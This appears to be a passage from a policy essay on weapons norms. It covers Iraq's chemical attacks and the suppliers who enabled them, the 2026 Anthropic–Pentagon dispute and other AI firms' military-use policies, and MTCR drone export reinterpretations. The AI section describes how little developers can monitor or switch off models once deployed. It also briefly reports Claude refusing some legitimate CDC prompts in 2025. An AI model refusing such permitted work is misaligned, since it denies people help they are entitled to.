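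Iran first complained to the UN in November 1983, and the Secretary-General eventually sent a series of specialists. *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations, 2002) sets out the specialists' findings and the Security Council's replies. Iran was not neutral, but the letter quotes UN documents by number and date.

| Report | Finding | Security Council's response |
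|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Aircraft had dropped chemical bombs on areas inspected in Iran | Statement of 30 March condemns the use and names no user |
| April 1985 | Mustard gas bombs had injured Iranian soldiers | Statement of 25 April names no user |
| March 1986 | Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces | Statement of 21 March names Iraqi forces |
| May 1987 | Iraqi forces had done so again, and gas had injured Iranian civilians and Iraqi soldiers | Statement of 14 May repeats the finding about Iraqi forces |
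| April 1988 | Chemical weapons had injured patients in Iran, many of them civilians | Resolution 612 of 9 May "expects both sides to refrain" |
| July and August 1988 | Use against Iranians had become more intense and frequent | Resolution 620 of 26 August condemns the use, without naming Iraq as the user |

The UN Security Council named Iraqi forces in 1986 and 1987, then went back to neutral wording in 1988, when Iraq was using more gas than before.

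### Keeping Iraq's name out

By November 1983 American intelligence had confirmed Iran's accusations and described Iraq's use of chemical weapons as "almost daily". *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003) collects declassified records of the American response. The State Department had limited itself to "close monitoring", citing American neutrality, the sensitivity of its sources and the low odds of achieving anything. When Donald Rumsfeld visited Baghdad in December as President Reagan's envoy, he did not mention chemical weapons to Saddam Hussein, but he raised them with the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, as one of several things that made it hard for the United States to help Iraq more.

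On 5 March 1984 the United States publicly condemned Iraq's use of chemical weapons, and its diplomats in Baghdad reported that the Iraqis seemed stunned. Nine days later the State Department told its delegation in Geneva to seek a motion of "no decision" on an Iranian draft resolution condemning Iraq, and to abstain if that failed. After the matter reached the Security Council, Nizar Hamdoon, who headed Iraq's diplomatic office in Washington, told an American official on 29 March that Iraq would prefer a statement by the Council's president to a resolution. He wanted the text to mention earlier resolutions and progress towards ending the war, and not to name any country as the user. The Council issued its statement the next day. The State Department noted in a memo that the statement "contains all three elements Hamdoon wanted".

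Dated cables from the officials involved are strong evidence that the United States shielded Iraq in 1984. They don't prove that the Council would otherwise have named Iraq. The investigators had not yet identified who used the weapons, and Britain and France had also asked the American ambassador for restraint.

The evidence for 1988 is thinner. In its letter, Iran blamed "political expediency" among Council members who wanted an arms embargo on Iran, but this is an accusation by the injured party. The Secretary-General had sent only a medical specialist that spring, who could establish that gas had injured the patients but not who had released it. That gave the Council some excuse for neutral wording, though it had already referred to Iraqi forces in its statement a year earlier.

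American analysts thought the mild response mattered. In November 1986 the CIA doubted that Iraq would give up chemical weapons, because the political consequences of using them had been "so small". On 28 April 1988 Allen, the intelligence officer responsible for warnings, told the CIA's director in *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare* (1988) that a "muted world response" had reduced the likely political consequences of chemical attacks on cities. In the earlier blame formula, S had fallen. Neither document records what Saddam was thinking. One State Department paper credited an American protest in November 1983 with stopping the attacks until February, but Iraq mostly used gas against Iranian offensives, so the attacks may have paused because of a lull in the fighting.

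### Chemicals from foreign firms

UNMOVIC, a UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes, found that over 200 foreign suppliers had provided major help to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. The suppliers included government agencies, companies and individual brokers. In December 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra* traced part of the trade to the Baghdad office of Karl Kolb, a West German seller of laboratory equipment, and its affiliate Pilot Plant. The men at the office denied supplying the means for chemical war.

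The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat is the best-documented seller. According to *Dutch Businessman Properly Convicted as Accomplice in Iraqi Mustard Gas Attack*, a summary of a European Court of Human Rights decision, he supplied more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard agent, between April 1984 and August 1988. After 1984, Iraq had no other supplier of the chemical. A tonne yields at most 1.3 tonnes of mustard, so his deliveries could have made about 1,400 tonnes. That is fourteen times the CIA's minimum figure for all the agent Iraq used in the early 1986 offensives, enough for several campaigns even if Iraq wasted half of it.

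A Dutch appeal court sentenced van Anraat to 17 years for aiding and abetting war crimes. As *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* explains, the judges found that he knew Iraq could and would use the resulting weapons against its enemies, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide.

These sales are the best-proved form of help, since inspectors traced the trade and a court tested the evidence against one seller. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a trader could sell for profit without his government wanting Iraq to have gas. In March 1984, for example, American officials stopped 22,000 pounds of another precursor, phosphorous fluoride, at a New York airport. Governments' usual failing was lax export control. By late 1986 the CIA believed that Western embargoes had slowed Iraq's programme and raised its costs without curtailing it, because Iraq bought through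 front companies and was learning to make the ingredients itself.

### Intelligence for the final offensives

The most serious charge against the United States is that it helped Iraq choose targets while knowing that Iraq would gas them. *Officers Say U.S. Aided Iraq in War Despite Use of Gas* (Tyler, 2002) reported that more than 60 officers of the Defense Intelligence Agency had secretly given Iraq details of Iranian deployments, plans for airstrikes and assessments of bomb damage. Most of the sources were anonymous. Colin Powell, formerly Reagan's national security adviser, called their description "dead wrong". Frank Carlucci, formerly Reagan's defence secretary, said he understood that Iraq had received only general information on Iranian forces, and that he had not known in advance of any chemical attacks.

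The Gazette's *America helped Saddam Hussein as he gassed Iran, CIA files show* (2013), which carried a *Foreign Policy* investigation, quoted Rick Francona, a retired air force colonel who had worked on the programme. Francona said that in late 1987 DIA analysts warned that Iran might capture Basra and win the war. Reagan wrote in the margin that an Iranian victory was "unacceptable", and the DIA then received permission to share satellite imagery and what Francona called "targeting packages". Iraq never announced that it would use nerve gas, Francona said, but "We already knew." Iraq used mustard and the nerve agent sarin before four major offensives in early 1988 that drew on the American intelligence. The CIA estimated that hundreds to thousands of people died in each case.

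Declassified CIA reports establish that senior officials knew about Iraqi gas attacks from 1983. The claim that American target information fed particular gas attacks rests mainly on testimony from Francona and the unnamed officers. Nelson, in *Foreign Policy magazine says US 'helped Saddam as he gassed Iran'*, objects that the documents show only that the US helped Iraq's defences while Iraq was using gas. That is a fair reading of the documents. But one of Tyler's officers said that the Iraqis had come to include chemical weapons in their fire plan for any large operation. If so, it was hard for the US to help with such an operation without also helping with the gas attacks.

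The officers had a serious defence, but its weak point was the assumption that Iraq would use gas whatever Washington did. They believed that Iraq was fighting for survival and that an Iranian victory would endanger Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Walter Lang, the senior DIA officer involved, told Tyler that the agency would never have accepted gas attacks on civilians but regarded battlefield use as "inevitable". If they were right, withholding the intelligence would mainly have helped Iran. But Iraq badly wanted the imagery, which gave Washington something to bargain with, and participants told Tyler that they had neither encouraged nor opposed the use of gas.

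### Halabja and the claim of shared blame

By the night of 15 March 1988, Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had nearly captured Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq. The next day, Iraqi forces began attacking it with mustard gas and sarin. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* gives death tolls of at least 3,200, based on a Kurdish researcher's list of names, and more than 5,500, according to Iran.

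On 23 March, State Department spokesman Charles Redman said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons and that there were "indications" Iran might have fired chemical shells too. A DIA report from the same day attributed most of the casualties to cyanogen chloride, which it said Iraq had never used and Iran had shown interest in.

The chemistry doesn't support that inference. Tabun can release hydrogen cyanide when it burns or breaks down, and a heavy dose of sarin leaves signs on a body similar to those of cyanide. Killing thousands of people with a cyanide agent would also have taken stocks, rocket batteries and training that Iran showed little sign of having. In a telex of 11 April, Iraqi military intelligence referred to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". The captured records discussed in the Wilson Center article contain no attempt to blame Iran for it.

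There is no proof that American officials spread the claim to protect Iraq. Doctors from Médecins sans Frontières who visited the town also thought cyanide very likely, so the analysts may have made an honest mistake. Iran did use some gas elsewhere. Iraqi intelligence recorded eight Iranian attacks with mustard, phosgene or an unidentified agent between April 1987 and May 1988. The statement that both sides had used chemical weapons was therefore false about Halabja and true of the war as a whole, though misleading about the scale of their use. In a recorded meeting in July 1987, Saddam's deputy had already proposed telling the UN that Iran had made chemical attacks too, and offering witnesses.

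### Export controls and a stronger treaty

The UN's 1984 findings embarrassed the countries whose firms had been selling to Iraq. Several tightened their export rules, but the rules differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. In June 1985 Australia brought fifteen countries and the European Commission together in Brussels to align their controls. The Australia Group, as it became known, is not based on a treaty, and its members apply the agreed lists through their own laws. Supplies to Iraq did not stop immediately, and van Anraat kept delivering for three more years.

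The UN also improved its ability to investigate in 1987 by setting up a standing mechanism, legally based on the Geneva Protocol, that lets the Secretary-General investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)* encouraged prompt use of such investigations, asked for stricter export controls and promised that the Council would consider "appropriate and effective measures" against any future use. The Council adopted it six days after the ceasefire, when a firm line could no longer make Iraq lose the war.

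The resolution also mentioned the talks on a full ban, which led to the Chemical Weapons Convention. States began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. It forbids parties to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which removes the old right to retaliate with them. Zanders notes that most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. Like the cluster munitions convention, it also bans helping anyone do what it prohibits, which could cover giving an ally targets for a gas attack. The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect member states.

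### Impunity or reform

One reading of this history is that later users learned from the tolerance of Iraq's chemical attacks that they could get away with their own. The evidence for this is good within the war itself. Iraq faced little punishment and escalated, using two thirds of its chemical weapons in the last 18 months. Iran learned from this too. In March 1984 a UN official warned that Iran might make its own chemical weapons if nobody condemned Iraq, and by 1987 Iran was using some.

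The lesson is harder to trace beyond the war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* points to Syria's attacks in its civil war, North Korea's 2017 assassination of Kim Jong-nam and Russia's 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, but these cases don't show that the governments involved had Iraq in mind. In 1986 the CIA feared that chemical weapons might return to ordinary arsenals and become politically acceptable, but most of the world renounced them, and no attack approached the scale of Iraq's for a quarter of a century.

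The opposite reading, that exposure produced the stronger treaty, fits the order of events. But negotiators had been discussing a ban since before the war, and the institute argues that the great powers accepted one partly because nuclear weapons had made their chemical arsenals redundant. Exposure probably helped most with export controls, since governments responded within months of the UN findings. The norm was also repaired too late to protect the people Iraq gassed in 1988. Both readings can be right, since Iraq's partners weakened the deterrent against using gas during the war and governments strengthened it afterwards, once they no longer needed Iraq to win.

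Russia's protection of Syria tested the new rules. After a large sarin attack in 2013, Russia and the United States negotiated a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention and gave up his declared stocks, but he kept some weapons. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had just blamed Assad's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia disputed the team's methods and evidence. Its public veto was blunter than the American lobbying that had kept Iraq's name out of a text in 1984. But no country has a veto in the OPCW, and in 2018 its members voted to let it identify perpetrators. Russia could still block punishment by the Security Council, but it could not stop OPCW investigators from attributing three attacks to Assad's forces in 2020.

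## AI use restrictions when a partner or rival supplier does the work

The firms and officers who helped Iraq could say they had supplied chemicals or satellite images, but Iraq had decided to use gas. Companies that sell AI to armed forces are in a similar position, since the customer decides what to do with the model. Some forbid customers to use their models in weapons or for mass surveillance. These restrictions can fail if the company cannot see what the customer is doing, or if the customer can get a comparable model from another supplier.

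The best-documented test is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the case records describe in unusual detail how an AI model reaches the military.

### How Claude reached the military

Anthropic trains Claude, cloud companies host it, and defence contractors build it into the software that officers use. One contractor is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence for commanders. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025.

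Those partners agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic wrote for defence work. It was looser than the commercial policy and allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

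On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see those scores, read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once a customer has deployed it. The military users who commit a breach, and perhaps the contractor whose software they are using, are therefore best placed to notice it, but they have little reason to tell Anthropic.

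Training a model to refuse a request is the only control that works no matter whose servers the model runs on, but it is imprecise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but the government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in their case against the company.

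### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

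*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gives different reasons for Anthropic's two refusals. Amodei, the company's chief executive, objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted. Better models and proper oversight could remove most of this objection.

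Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up, so a promise to stay within the law would not have reassured him.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed openly about whether a supplier could write these limits into a contract. They also differed on surveillance, because Parnell's denial covered only illegal surveillance and left out the legal kinds that worried Amodei.

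### Who should decide

The government's best argument is democratic. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company who has written a stricter rule. The government also has a practical argument. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may decline government business, but argued that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

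These arguments work well against a supplier that wants to supervise operations, but less well against one that says in advance what its product may not be used for and offers to leave. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. The restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

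A "lawful use" clause also leaves much of its interpretation to the customer. In classified work, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and outsiders may not learn of the decision for years. The clause does limit the customer if those lawyers are independent and the law is clear. In Amodei's example of purchased data, the law arguably permits something many voters would oppose.

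### The designation and the courts

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger and as essential.

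The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower than his post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only Claude's use in work directly under Pentagon contracts.

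The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued twice. The California case concerned a procurement law aimed at the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and violated the statute. She noted that the Pentagon had backed away from its original fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, and that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say "we are very close here" on a new contract.

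In Washington, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's use of a 2018 supply chain security law to exclude Claude, and lost. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

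Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

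Anthropic went into December with a win under one statute and a loss under the other. Winning under both would still not oblige the Pentagon to accept its restrictions, since Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. Anthropic's lack of access to its deployed models helped its case before Lin, because a company that cannot see or switch off its model is poorly placed to sabotage an operation. That lack of access also meant that Anthropic's public promise about surveillance and autonomous weapons depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

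### When a partner uses the model

Hours after the designation, American forces reportedly used Claude in their operations in Iran. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites reports in *The Wall Street Journal* and Axios that Claude, inside Palantir's Maven system, helped with intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield simulations. Claude was also reportedly key to the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

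None of these tasks, as described, broke Anthropic's two restrictions. Amodei had publicly listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses of Claude that he was proud of. People who think an AI model should not help plan air strikes have good reason to object to Anthropic's policy, but the company was not using Palantir or the Pentagon to get around that policy. Anthropic openly accepted some blame by selling to the military at all.

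The case does show how easily the route could open. If a contractor connected Claude to a system that selects and attacks targets without a person, Anthropic might learn of it from a newspaper. Selling into a classified network lowers p, the chance of detection in the blame formula, and lets the developer say truthfully that it didn't know. Anthropic's ignorance would be easier to believe than Germany's about the American cluster shells, because classified networks exist to keep outsiders out, but Anthropic knew this when it chose to supply them.

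Asking questions was also risky for Anthropic. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. He later explained that he meant a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor that supports military operations. The court record does not show what the worry was. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of its technology, and Scientific American reported that the company denied intending to signal disapproval of a specific operation. A supplier that cannot see its customer's prompts has to rely on such conversations, and here the customer treated one as evidence of hostility.

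OpenAI and Microsoft came closer to the partner route in 2023. OpenAI's usage policy then banned "military and warfare" uses, but Microsoft, the company's largest investor, sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. In April 2024 The Intercept reported that Microsoft had pitched DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to the Pentagon in October 2023 as a way to help train battle management systems. Microsoft said the Pentagon had not begun using DALL-E, and OpenAI said it had played no part in the pitch. The reporting does not show that a sale followed. A sale would have closely resembled the weapons cases, because a partner would have supplied what the developer had promised to withhold, and the developer could have said it had sold nothing.

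### When the customer changes supplier

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, which sounded much like the terms the Pentagon had just refused. But the clause OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Anthropic had wanted a limit that applied regardless of what the law allowed. OpenAI said its contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by rewriting a policy. What human control those policies require is disputed.

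OpenAI also limited the Pentagon to using its models through the cloud. Its national security chief argued that this rules out autonomous weapons, because they have to run their models on the device. The limit probably does exclude a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. It does less to exclude a system that chooses targets on a distant server and sends the coordinates to a weapon. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

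Anthropic kept its promise and wasn't using OpenAI as a partner. The Pentagon went to other suppliers instead. Hiebert notes that Elon Musk's xAI also began providing its Grok model for military use. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move to other suppliers was nearly complete. The reporting doesn't show that these suppliers have helped with the two uses Anthropic refused, but because they are now available, Anthropic's refusal no longer prevents those uses.

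The closest weapons parallel is the buyer of chemical precursors who shopped among countries with different export rules. Suppose n companies could each supply a suitable model, and each independently refuses a particular use with probability q. The chance that all of them refuse is qⁿ. With four companies, that chance is 66% if q is 0.9 and 24% if q falls to 0.7.

Real companies watch each other, so their choices are not independent. Anthropic estimated that the full designation would cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Associations of other technology companies told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Punishing one company can therefore lower q for all of them. Hiebert quotes Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, who warned of a "race to the bottom" if the Pentagon rewards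 the first company willing to cross an ethical line. Support for a refusal can also spread. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief backing Anthropic, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over the company's deal.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Its engineers took no further part in Maven, as the protesters had asked, but other contractors continued the work, and Palantir went on to build the Maven system in which Claude later ran. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Anthropic dispute as an apparent return to the tensions over Maven.

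### When the supplier has an off switch

Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer in 2025. In August *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after an internal review found evidence supporting parts of the report.

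Microsoft had more information and control than Anthropic because it ran the servers. It said it had not read the customer's files, but its business records showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. It could also switch services off. Even so, it acted only after journalists had exposed the project. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that Israel's military was breaking Microsoft's terms.

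The customer could also leave. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August story. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft ended its own involvement and showed other customers that it might enforce its terms, but it kept its other business with the Israeli military, and the surveillance may well have continued. Israel's defence ministry was also a much less dangerous customer to offend than the Pentagon, which could threaten Anthropic's sales to every other defence contractor.

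### Rewriting the promise

A company can often delete its own restrictions when they become inconvenient. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. The old ban was so broad that, read literally, it would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to summarise records. But by December OpenAI had agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones.

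Google dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not list any applications it would refuse to build.

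Neither company needed a partner or a strained definition. As with Hegseth's landmine memo, no outside procedure stood in the way.

The changes are better evidence of norm erosion than the Anthropic dispute is, because several companies moved in the same direction. Meta made an exception to its military ban in November 2024, so three of the largest AI developers loosened their restrictions within 13 months. The justifications also changed. OpenAI argued in 2024 that helpful military work should fall outside its ban, which is an application dispute. By 2025 Google was arguing that the competition made it important for companies and democratic governments to work together on national security, and it no longer offered a list of exceptions to a general refusal. It is less clear that the companies ever shared a norm, because they had written separate policies with different wording, and Google's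 pledge had followed a revolt by its staff.

### Models that nobody can recall

Meta's ban was harder to enforce than any of these because the company publishes its Llama models' weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own computers. Although Meta's licence prohibited military and espionage uses, Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off.

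Three days later Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, use Llama. The timing doesn't prove that the report prompted the decision. The best defence of the decision is that the ban had been restraining law-abiding American contractors while researchers linked to a rival army ignored it. Defenders of Türkiye's cluster munition sale made much the same argument about Ukraine and Russia.

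Meta's approval of American contractors is comparable to an open arms transfer, since Meta chose the recipients and announced the decision. The Chinese case does not fit the partner route well, because Meta did not choose those researchers and nothing suggests that it wanted them to do something it was unwilling to do itself. Publishing weights is more like publishing a weapon design than shipping shells to an ally. A laboratory with a copy of Llama can use it indefinitely and copy it for others without asking anyone, whereas a cluster shell explodes once and Türkiye needed American permission to pass its stocks on. Meta can therefore dependably refuse access only before it releases the weights.

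## Narrowing definitions: export drones and tear gas

OpenAI and Google could delete their restrictions because they had written them. A government that shares a rule with dozens of others cannot delete it alone, but it can announce that it defines a term in the rule more narrowly than other members had assumed. The rule stays in force and the government still claims to support it, but the rule now covers fewer weapons.

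The opportunity to narrow a definition usually comes from the gap Búzás described between a rule's wording and its purpose. Negotiators worried about nuclear missiles write a rule based on range and weight. Years later, a government wants to sell something that the rule covers but that seems to have little to do with the original worry, so it interprets the rule to exclude that item. If other governments raise few objections, the next interpretation can start from the narrower definition.

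A narrower definition can improve a country's record on paper while its exports rise. Suppose foreign buyers ask a supplier for 60 large drones and 40 cruise missiles, and it refuses 90 of the 100. It then decides that the rule no longer covers drones. When the same requests come in again, it sells 50 drones and refuses 38 of the 40 missiles. Its refusal rate under the rule has risen from 90% to 95%, but it now exports 52 weapons instead of 10.

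### The missile regime's strictest category

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the weapons agreement most like voluntary AI commitments, because its members promised restraint without signing a treaty. Seven industrial countries announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It has no court or inspectors, and each government applies the shared guidelines through its own export laws.

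The guidelines aim to limit the spread of systems, "other than manned aircraft", that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The strictest controls apply to Category I, which includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. MTCR members accept "a strong presumption to deny such transfers", regardless of their purpose. They may approve exceptions "only on rare occasions" and after binding assurances from the buyer's government. Category II includes missiles and drones that can fly 300 km but can't carry 500 kg that far. Governments judge those case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control office.

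The two numbers came from a Pentagon working group in 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reprints Richard Speier's account of how the group chose them. A staff member at a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group took 300 km from a map of Korea, the smallest theatre where it expected such missiles to spread.

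The list of Category I items explicitly names target drones and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles. But each government keeps a good deal of freedom, because the decision to export remains "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government". Washington later found this phrase useful.

### From a speed limit to a fighter jet

In March 2018 the United States asked the other members to treat drones slower than 800 km/h, apart from cruise missiles, under the looser rules of Category II. American officials argued for this at nine regime meetings over two years, and offered a compromise threshold of 700 km/h to leave a wider gap between these drones and known cruise missiles. But the regime decides by consensus, and some members would not agree. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state who had led the effort, complained in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that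 a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" (presumably Russia, a member) could hold up any reform. The regime then cancelled its 2020 meetings, and the Commerce Department told Congress that it saw "no venues for further progress", according to the Congressional Research Service.

On 24 July 2020 the White House invoked "national discretion" and made the change for American exports alone, using 800 km/h rather than the 700 km/h it had offered its partners. Ford said the wider gap was unnecessary because the new policy did not apply to cruise missiles, but the original proposal had also excluded them.

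Ford insisted that the policy kept to the letter and spirit of the guidelines. He thought other members had wrongly come to treat the strong presumption as a flat ban. He argued that a presumption can be overcome, and that the presumption of innocence would be useless if no evidence could overcome it.

He was right about the word, but the comparison weakens his argument. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the United States overcame the presumption of denial for a whole class of drones before any buyer had applied. It defined that class by speed, which the Category I definition doesn't mention. American officials still had to examine each sale, but approval no longer had to be rare. The sovereignty clause made the new reading at least arguable, as an evasion in Búzás's sense has to be.

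The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) gave the F-16 as the model and reported that the change would let Washington "sidestep" the regime. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes a State Department factsheet in which the department said the decision "advances reforms" made in 2020. The department added that the regime was still "an important component of U.S. national security policy".

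This reading is much harder to reconcile with the text. In 2020 officials accepted that large drones belonged to Category I and argued about how firmly to refuse their export. The new policy treats them like manned aircraft, which the guidelines exempt, even though the guidelines' list includes unmanned aircraft.

### One Reaper under three tests

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that the American military and the CIA have flown over Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. It costs about $30 million and can stay in the air for more than 30 hours, according to AM 920 The Answer's *US gives initial approval for Qatar to purchase MQ-9 armed drones*. It would need to average only 10 km/h to cover 300 km in that time, and it can still fly well beyond 300 km with a heavy load. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Reaper among the Category I drones affected by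 the 2020 policy, so it also meets the 500 kg test.

Under the 1987 guidelines, an American official refuses a sale of the drone unless there is an exceptional reason to approve it. Under the 2020 policy, the official weighs the sale on its merits because the drone's maximum speed is below 800 km/h. Since September 2025, speed has not mattered, and the official reviews the sale roughly as they would the sale of an F-16. The table also includes two other weapons, both able to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

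| Test | Reaper | Combat drone flying at 900 km/h | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 guidelines | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
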